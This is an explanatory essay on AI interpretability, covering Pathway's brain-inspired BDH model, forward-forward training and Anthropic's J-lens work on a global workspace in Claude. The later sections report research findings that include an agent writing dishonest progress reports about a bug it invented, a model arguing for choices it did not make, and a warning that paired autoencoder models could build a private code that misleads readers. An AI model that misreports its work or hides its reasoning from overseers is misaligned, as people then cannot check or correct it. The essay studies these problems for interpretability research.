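1. Active neurons send signals through their synapses, so neuron j receives aⱼ = Σᵢ σᵢⱼxᵢ.
2. The Hebbian rule updates the synapses.
3. Fixed connections pass the signals a on to other neurons. Each neuron subtracts its inhibitory input from its excitatory input, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by its own x to get its new y.
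4. Other fixed connections use the y values to update x for the next layer.

Kosowski and colleagues interpret this as a kind of reasoning. If neurons i and j stand for facts, a strong synapse between them makes the model more likely to move from the first fact to the second. This is close to the network of numbered nodes that Byrnes imagined as an example of something people couldn't read.

Replacing negative values with zero makes the activations positive and leaves most of them at zero. Only about 5% of the y values are active at a time, though the share depends on how predictable the text is. In one layer of a small test model, it was 4% to 7.5% while the model memorized a random eight-letter word, and about 2.5% when the word was repeated.

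The version that Pathway trained is less like a brain than this description suggests. Its neurons don't have separate wires to one another. They communicate through a shared list of 256 numbers, which the paper compares to radio. The model also stores its memory in a compressed form, so the researchers had to reconstruct the synapses before they could study them. They trained the model by backpropagation, the standard method for deep networks, which works backward from an error to adjust every parameter. On language and translation tasks, it performed about as well as transformers of the same size built like GPT-2. (The transformer is the design behind most large language models.)

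### A synapse for currencies

The model in the synapse experiment had about 38 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. It learned to continue and translate proceedings of the European Parliament in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Kosowski and colleagues reconstructed the synapses of one group of neurons in one of the model's eight layers, then searched for synapses whose values distinguished sentences that mention a concept from sentences that don't.

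The paper shows two synapses, one that gets stronger after the name of a currency and one that gets stronger after the name of a country. Both work across languages, so "livre sterling" strengthens the currency synapse just as "British Pound" does.

To test the currency synapse, the researchers had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. Pairing each currency sentence with each politics sentence gives 2,500 pairs, and the currency sentence produced the higher value in 2,368 of them (95%). The researchers report no such test for the country synapse.

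The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the search covered at least 150 million possible synapses, because the probability of a result this strong by chance was below 1 in 100 trillion for any one synapse. The label is less certain, since a synapse that responded to money in general, or to prices and trade, could have passed the same test. A harder test would have used sentences about wages or budgets that name no currency as the comparison.

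The paper also doesn't report the same search on a transformer, although the team trained transformers of similar size for other comparisons. Learning to translate should favor representing "livre sterling" and "British Pound" alike, whatever the model's design. Kosowski and colleagues acknowledge evidence that transformers have monosemantic neurons for important concepts.

Without that comparison, it is hard to credit the architecture with the result. The researchers found the synapses by using sentences they had already sorted by concept, much as McGrath's team used known chess concepts to probe AlphaZero. BDH's design may have made the search easier, but nobody has measured by how much.

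No outside group appears to have published a test of BDH's readable synapses. Outside assessments have looked at performance instead. *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines*, an undated replication, reports that BDH predicted text better than four other designs at 25 to 100 million parameters. This result calls for caution because the replication gives the wrong title for Pathway's paper and its BDH models got slightly worse as they grew.

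### Sparsity, width or human-likeness?

Kosowski and colleagues write that the synapses' selectivity "stems directly from sparsity of neuron activations". A synapse grows only when two neurons fire in succession, so it can be more selective than either neuron. If one neuron responds to money and weather, and the other to money and music, the synapse between them will mostly respond to money. If each neuron fired on 5% of words, independently of the other, both would fire on only 0.25% of words.

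This explanation does not require the model to think like a person. Sparse activity is brain-like in a sense, since concept cells in the human brain also fire rarely, but it is a property of the signals, and we can infer little from it about which concepts a system forms. One could multiply the activations of pairs of neurons in a transformer, add up the products over a text, and search the results in the same way.

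The number of neurons may also matter. Pathway's 25-million-parameter model has 32,768 neurons, while the transformer of the same size in the same paper has 1,920 in the widest part of each layer. A network with more neurons has less need for superposition. But the neurons still communicate through 256 numbers, so features may well overlap there.

Kosowski and colleagues note that engineers can also make ordinary transformers sparse by changing their architecture, and sparse autoencoders do something similar after training. But *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out that even when a sparse description of the activations exists, its parts may not mean anything to people.

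One of Pathway's experiments suggests that the less brain-like parts of the method were important. During normal training, backpropagation also carries errors back to earlier points in the text. When the researchers turned this off, the model could still predict language somewhat, but it could no longer match concepts between languages, which is the ability that made the currency synapse impressive. The experiment was preliminary, and the researchers hadn't adapted the model to this kind of training, so a better local learning rule might do more.

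A fair test would compare four models trained on the same text, with or without Hebbian memory and with sparse or dense activations. If the sparse models were equally readable with and without Hebbian memory, its resemblance to synapses would not explain their readability.

### Shorter wires and local learning

Locality, which went with readability in the vision models, is another property that engineers can impose. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark did so in 2023 with brain-inspired modular training. They assigned each neuron a position in space and penalized long connections, since long nerve fibers are costly for a brain. In essence, training minimized

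prediction error + λ Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of a connection, dᵢⱼ is its length and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method also swapped neurons' positions when this shortened the connections. On small tasks, such as calculating formulas, the networks formed modules that people could see in a diagram. A network that had to calculate two unrelated formulas, for example, could split into two separate parts.

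The diagram includes the connections, so reading it comes closer to following a computation than labeling a synapse does. But the tasks were small, and the researchers already knew what structure to look for. They took a constraint on the brain's wiring and applied it to otherwise ordinary networks.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, borrowed a way of learning. In forward-forward training, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer learns from its own activity, with no error signal from later layers. This is arguably closer to how the brain learns than backpropagation is. For each layer, Tang and colleagues measured

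G = (h₁² + h₂² + … + hₖ²) / k

where h₁ to hₖ are the activations of the k neurons in use. Training raised G for pairs of images from the same category and lowered it for pairs from different categories.

Researchers attached a three-layer module of this kind to CLIP, which had already been trained in the ordinary way. The module gave each broad, human-defined category its own neurons. Human concepts were built into the design, so we can't credit the learning rule alone with any human-like groupings.

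To measure readability, the researchers found the 20 images that most activated each neuron and kept the neurons whose images were most alike. A language model described the images and proposed one explanation per neuron. Two language models then checked whether the explanation fit each description, and both marked it as fitting for about 83% of the images across 430 neurons. The paper doesn't explain how its rule of choosing 20 neurons per layer led to 430.

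The selection favored readable neurons. The judges also saw only descriptions of images that activated the neuron, so an explanation as vague as "an everyday object" could have scored well. Tang and colleagues didn't score a sparse autoencoder for comparison. In their examples, neurons in deeper layers responded to more abstract concepts: eggnog in the first layer, chains, padlocks and necklaces in the second, and water in the background in the third. The only evidence for this pattern is a selection of pictures.

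They also trained whole networks by this method, but tested only their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the network was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 65.9% for one trained by backpropagation. A network trained entirely by this method would therefore currently be less accurate, and it remains unknown whether it would be more readable.

### Reasoning without a written trace

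Pathway's later work may make its models harder to follow. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, present a system that skips this. It reads some examples into its memory S, then repeatedly updates a list of numbers H:

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

Only the final H becomes an answer. Engdahl and colleagues consider this an advantage because writing takes time and money, and one list of numbers can hold several partial solutions at once.

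ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Given two attempts at each puzzle, the system solved 29.5% of them, at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low setting, solved 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, though OpenAI has since cut the model's price by 80%.

The saving also removes a text that people could have checked. Such texts can be incomplete or misleading, but if the household adviser reasoned like BDH-CQ, the couple would have nothing to read except the recommendation. Engdahl and colleagues suggest that future versions could write out some steps when people need to verify them. The couple would then have to trust that those steps matched the hidden ones.

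Researchers can still learn from a system's mistakes when it leaves no written trace. After seeing examples with at most four bars, BDH-CQ never sorted eight bars correctly in 24 attempts. When one of the examples had eight bars, it succeeded 13 times. In 52 puzzles from another set of 160, it solved only one or two of the three test grids. Applying the right rule should solve all three, so BDH-CQ evidently wasn't doing that consistently, though the results don't show what it was doing instead.

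Outsiders can't easily inspect the system to find out, because Pathway keeps its dimensions and exact update rules secret. The paper describes an independent audit, but two of the paper's co-authors from other institutions carried it out, and they checked the scores without access to the weights. Engdahl and colleagues call the design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". That description is fair, but it gives less reason to expect human-like concepts than if the design imitated the brain.

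### From labeled synapses to a readable system

The currency synapse's activity shows that currencies have come up in the text, but not what the model will do with this information. If a synapse means that one fact suggests another, as Kosowski and colleagues propose, a reader also needs to know what the neurons at its two ends stand for, and the researchers don't label them. The signal then passes through fixed connections to other neurons, which change other synapses, and this repeats in every layer. The researchers don't report changing the synapse's value to see whether the translation changed, so it isn't clear how much the model relies on that synapse.

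This problem extends beyond BDH. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of interpretability research, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) find that most studies address parts of the task, such as locating a feature, but don't explain a whole network.

In another of Pathway's experiments, researchers trained one copy of a small English–Spanish model further on French and another on Portuguese, then joined the copies side by side without any more training. The combined model translated French and Portuguese into English almost as well as the separate models had. This suggests that the neurons largely kept their functions, which is encouraging for efforts to label them. But when the model had to translate "This is a clear statement" into French, one of its answers mixed French with Portuguese: "C'está uma declaração clare." To predict that sentence, researchers would have needed not only labels for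 the French and Portuguese neurons but also an understanding of how the two sets jointly determined each word.

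## The reportable part of a language model's processing

Pathway's researchers don't report changing their currency synapse to test its effect. Researchers at Anthropic have run tests of that kind on Claude, an ordinary transformer whose design isn't based on the brain. They found a small part of its processing that people can read as a list of words. This part behaves in several ways like the part of human thinking that people can report.

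### Global workspace theory

People can't describe how they keep their balance or work out the grammar of a sentence. But someone planning dinner can talk about the plan, keep it in mind on the way to the shop, and change it if the shop has no onions. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory as an explanation for this difference in 1988, and neuroscientists later developed it into a theory about neurons. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialized systems that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all these systems can use it. One of them produces speech, so people can report what is in the workspace but not most of what happens outside it.

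In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, describe how information enters the workspace in people. When a faint stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, brain activity jumps after about a quarter of a second to a strong, widespread state, which they call ignition. The workspace can hold only a little information at once, so people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person dressed as a gorilla. Philosophers dispute whether the theory also explains what experience feels like, but readability depends only on which information a system can use and report.

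Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in Claude, mainly in the Sonnet 4.5 version. They started with reportability, searching for internal patterns that the model could put into words.

### The Jacobian lens

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for each token in its vocabulary, which determines the next word. The numbers in the middle layers come with no such translation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, provides one by finding the words that a pattern makes the model more likely to produce later:

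1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
2. For each position t in a passage, calculate how a tiny change to each number at layer ℓ would change each number at the end of the model, both at that position and at later ones. The resulting table of slopes is called a Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over all positions and passages, which leaves one table, J, for each layer.
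4. To read a new list of numbers h, multiply it by the table for its layer, then apply the model's own final step to get a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

In symbols:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all passages and all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W holds a row of weights for each token, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

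Suppose a layer has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and its table swaps them, giving (1, 2). If the final step scores "legs" by the first number and "spider" by the second, "spider" ranks first, 2 to 1. Applying the final step directly to (2, 1) would put "legs" first. Researchers already used that shortcut, called the logit lens, but it works poorly in earlier layers, which arrange their information differently.

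The averaging matters because a pattern can have odd effects in a particular context. If a prompt contained the instruction "answer yes if you are thinking of debt", the pattern for debt would make the model more likely to output "yes". Averaging over unrelated passages mostly removes such effects and leaves the words that the pattern generally makes more likely.

An independent article, *J-Space* (2026), applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared in the readout at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, the readout shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The prompt doesn't mention spiders, so the readout seems to show an intermediate step. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

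Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a combination of enough directions could reproduce almost any activation and would reveal little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count as readable only the part of an activation that they can rebuild from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space.

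### Testing for a workspace

A readable pattern might accompany the model's reasoning without affecting it, as can happen with a pattern found by a probe. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how far an activation extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. When they did this while Sonnet 4.5 was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its answer changed from 8 to 6.

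The tests covered five properties that the contents of a workspace should have. People can report these contents, control them deliberately, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, and automatic processing can happen without them.

To test reporting, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the model gave that answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. They then split the model's full pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. When they made equally large changes using each part, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

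The model also had some control over these patterns. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" in later layers. Concepts the model was told to ignore were less prominent than those it was told to concentrate on, but more prominent than those that weren't mentioned. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

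To test reasoning more broadly, the researchers used 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Swapping that step produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the spider swap didn't work just because the spider pattern contained some of the pattern for "8", since both swaps should then have worked at the same depth.

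In one example, a reader can almost follow the computation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number at the top of the readouts from the larger Opus 4.5 was first 21, then 42, and finally 49. A person can check these steps against the correct method, though the readouts don't show how the model added or multiplied.

A single pattern could also serve several tasks. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to fit China. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76, which rose to 101 when the swap was made at double strength. The swap failed most often when the original concept was weakly present in the readout.

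The clearest evidence for a division between flexible and automatic processing came from a passage in Spanish. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" and gave the model several tasks:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
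| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The model must still have represented the language as Spanish somewhere, because it kept writing Spanish. Sometimes information that a model uses automatically doesn't appear in the readout at all. Claude tracks line length to break lines in the right place, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked about the length.

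Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to repeat some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Nanda reports that the central findings held up, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or the team made a mistake. On factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so that test didn't clearly show reasoning in Qwen.

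### What survives without it

At any one layer, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. *J-Space* points out that variance measures the size of signals rather than their content, so this percentage isn't the J-space's share of the model's information. About 25 token directions are active at a time, but many are near-synonyms or parts of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the readouts at any point, counting all the layers involved.

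To find out what the model could do without this part, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the removal wouldn't directly prevent it from answering. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. When they removed directions across the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

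The model's performance on mathematical problems was much less affected when it could write out its working, presumably because it could store intermediate results in its written text instead of in the J-space. A readable J-space would therefore be most useful where a model doesn't write down its reasoning.

### What the lens misses

The standard lens can label a pattern only with a single token. It labels photosynthesis with the fragment "phot", and a reader has to combine "prompt" and "injection" to recognize an attack that hides instructions in a text. Gurnee and colleagues built a version that covers about 12,700 common words, including words longer than one token, but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance. A concept that takes a sentence to express, such as households that miss a payment soon after moving, might not appear in either version.

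The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The model may have nothing reportable there yet, or the lens may fail to detect what is reportable. Some readouts in later layers also make no sense to people. The researchers found that most features from a sparse autoencoder lay outside the J-space, and that many of these concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

The readout also doesn't show how its concepts relate to each other. If the household adviser's readout contained "debt", "income" and "sell", the couple still couldn't tell how the adviser had used their debt. Researchers could learn more by swapping one concept for another and seeing how the advice changed. But if the adviser had learned to treat certain neighborhoods unfavorably as a matter of routine, that habit might never appear in the readout.

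### How far the likeness to the brain goes

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research and see several close parallels with the brain. The J-space holds little at a time, the model can report what is in it, and only deliberate reasoning, not routine processing, depends on it. Its contents spread widely through the network, as the theory predicts. Gurnee's team found, for example, that the next layer's processing amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

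The draft Dehaene and Naccache first read did not include ignition, and Anthropic's team then tested for it. They blended the input patterns for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they shifted sharply toward one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but Dehaene and Naccache still say a full demonstration is lacking.

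They also describe differences that further tests are unlikely to remove. Their theory predicts that the brain has special workspace neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. Activity in the brain circulates and continues without any input, but in a transformer it passes through the layers once for each token. Claude can also look back at every earlier token in a conversation, whereas people forget. It has no body, and a conversation doesn't change its long-term connections.

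In the same *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues doubt that the evidence establishes a single workspace. The reportable patterns might be separate mechanisms that the lens detects together because they all affect later words. Whether there is a single workspace matters less for readability than whether the patterns influence the answer, which the swaps tested directly.

### Descriptions in full sentences

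In May 2026, Anthropic had introduced another way to read activations, called a natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. This works like a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle instead of a list of features, so it can describe relationships between concepts, which the J-lens can't.

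Nobody knows the true meaning of an activation, so researchers can't check a description directly. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, they judge it by how accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation, and training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help. This test is sensible but weaker than it sounds, because the two copies train together and could develop a private code in which a false statement reliably stands for a certain pattern. The second copy would then rebuild the activation accurately from a description that misleads human readers. Gurnee and colleagues warn of this risk, and Nanda doesn't trust the descriptions enough to treat them as the truth when testing other methods.

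### Asking the model

A simpler approach would be to ask a model what is going on inside it. Gurnee's team tested this by adding the pattern for a concept, such as lightning, while the model read a message saying that researchers might have planted a thought. Sonnet 4.5 named the planted concept in about 54% of trials. Disabling the 1% of attention components that best relay J-space patterns from one token to another cut the rate to 9%, while disabling random components had no such effect. The reports therefore depended on the model's internal state rather than on guessing.

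However, the researchers had started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so this test measured whether the model could name the thought, not whether it could detect one. When they planted no pattern, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". That word had appeared in the readout while the model was reading the question, so even this answer may have reflected its internal state.

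Models do worse at explaining how they reached an answer. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2025 study by the same Anthropic group, in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. Another of Gurnee's experiments resembles the study in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. The researchers took pairs of options where Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one, then started its reply with the other. In 88% of cases, it went on to argue for that option. The word "BUT" was prominent in the readout at that point, though the model didn't object in its reply. When the planted statement was a factual error or an obviously wrong choice by someone else, the model defended it only 3% of the time.

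Descriptions of experience are even harder to interpret. Removing J-space patterns made Claude's accounts of its own experience flat and mechanical, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of a person opening an unexpected letter. Claude's vivid language about itself may therefore come from a general ability to write about experience.

This evidence suggests that models, like people, are better at reporting what is in the reportable part of their processing than at explaining how they use that information. Researchers can check a model's report against its activations, but they can't yet do a similar check for most of what people say about their own thinking.

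### Organization or vocabulary

Claude's workspace-like organization could explain why people can read part of its processing, and that explanation would support the case for brain-like AI. Training on human text could also explain it. The J-lens gets its labels from the model's vocabulary, which consists mostly of pieces of human language.

Vocabulary affects what the lens can show. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's team found that such tokens tended to appear in the readout when a sentence was ambiguous, and that suppressing them made the model worse at recognizing puns and continuing rhymes. Nanda suspects that other models have similar patterns, but a lens limited to single English tokens would have no label for them.

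Training a model to say certain things in one situation can also change what it silently represents, and how it reasons, in another. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, in cases where an agent that had invented a software bug had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" became more common in the readouts. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the dishonesty score to 0.22.

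The readable part of the processing, a small set of word-related patterns, carries many of the intermediate steps. Vocabulary alone can't explain this, because a model trained on text could have reasoned in patterns unrelated to words and translated the result only in its last few layers. The lens would then have shown little beyond what the model was about to say. Nanda suggests that using word-related patterns for intermediate steps is efficient, because many parts of the network need to use the same concept and one of those uses is saying it.

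The organization makes the readout informative, and the text supplies the labels. Neither required copying the brain. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace even in a version of the model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. This finding doesn't fully separate the two explanations, since human text also records how people reason. A better test would be to train the same kind of network on something without words, such as chess moves. If it developed a similar workspace, the J-lens would label the patterns with moves, and a reader could learn little about a concept like king safety from a list of likely moves.

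The human brain is also evidence against organization as the main explanation. It has the original workspace, yet neuroscientists still need hours of recordings paired with known words to decode even the gist of a story. Applying the J-lens to a brain would require calculating how a small change in each neuron would affect everything the person might later say, which they can't do. Engineers could do this for a brain-like AI in software if it had learned to speak, but the lens would probably show only what the AI could put into words.

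This fits Byrnes's remark that language models may have a safety advantage because they rely on human concepts. Nanda expects that if developers trained models to reason at length in lists of numbers instead of text, the models' patterns could drift away from human language, which might shrink this advantage. Gurnee and colleagues note that the human workspace contains images and planned movements as well as words, probably because people do more than talk. An AI with a more human-like workspace might therefore have more thoughts that a lens based on words would miss.
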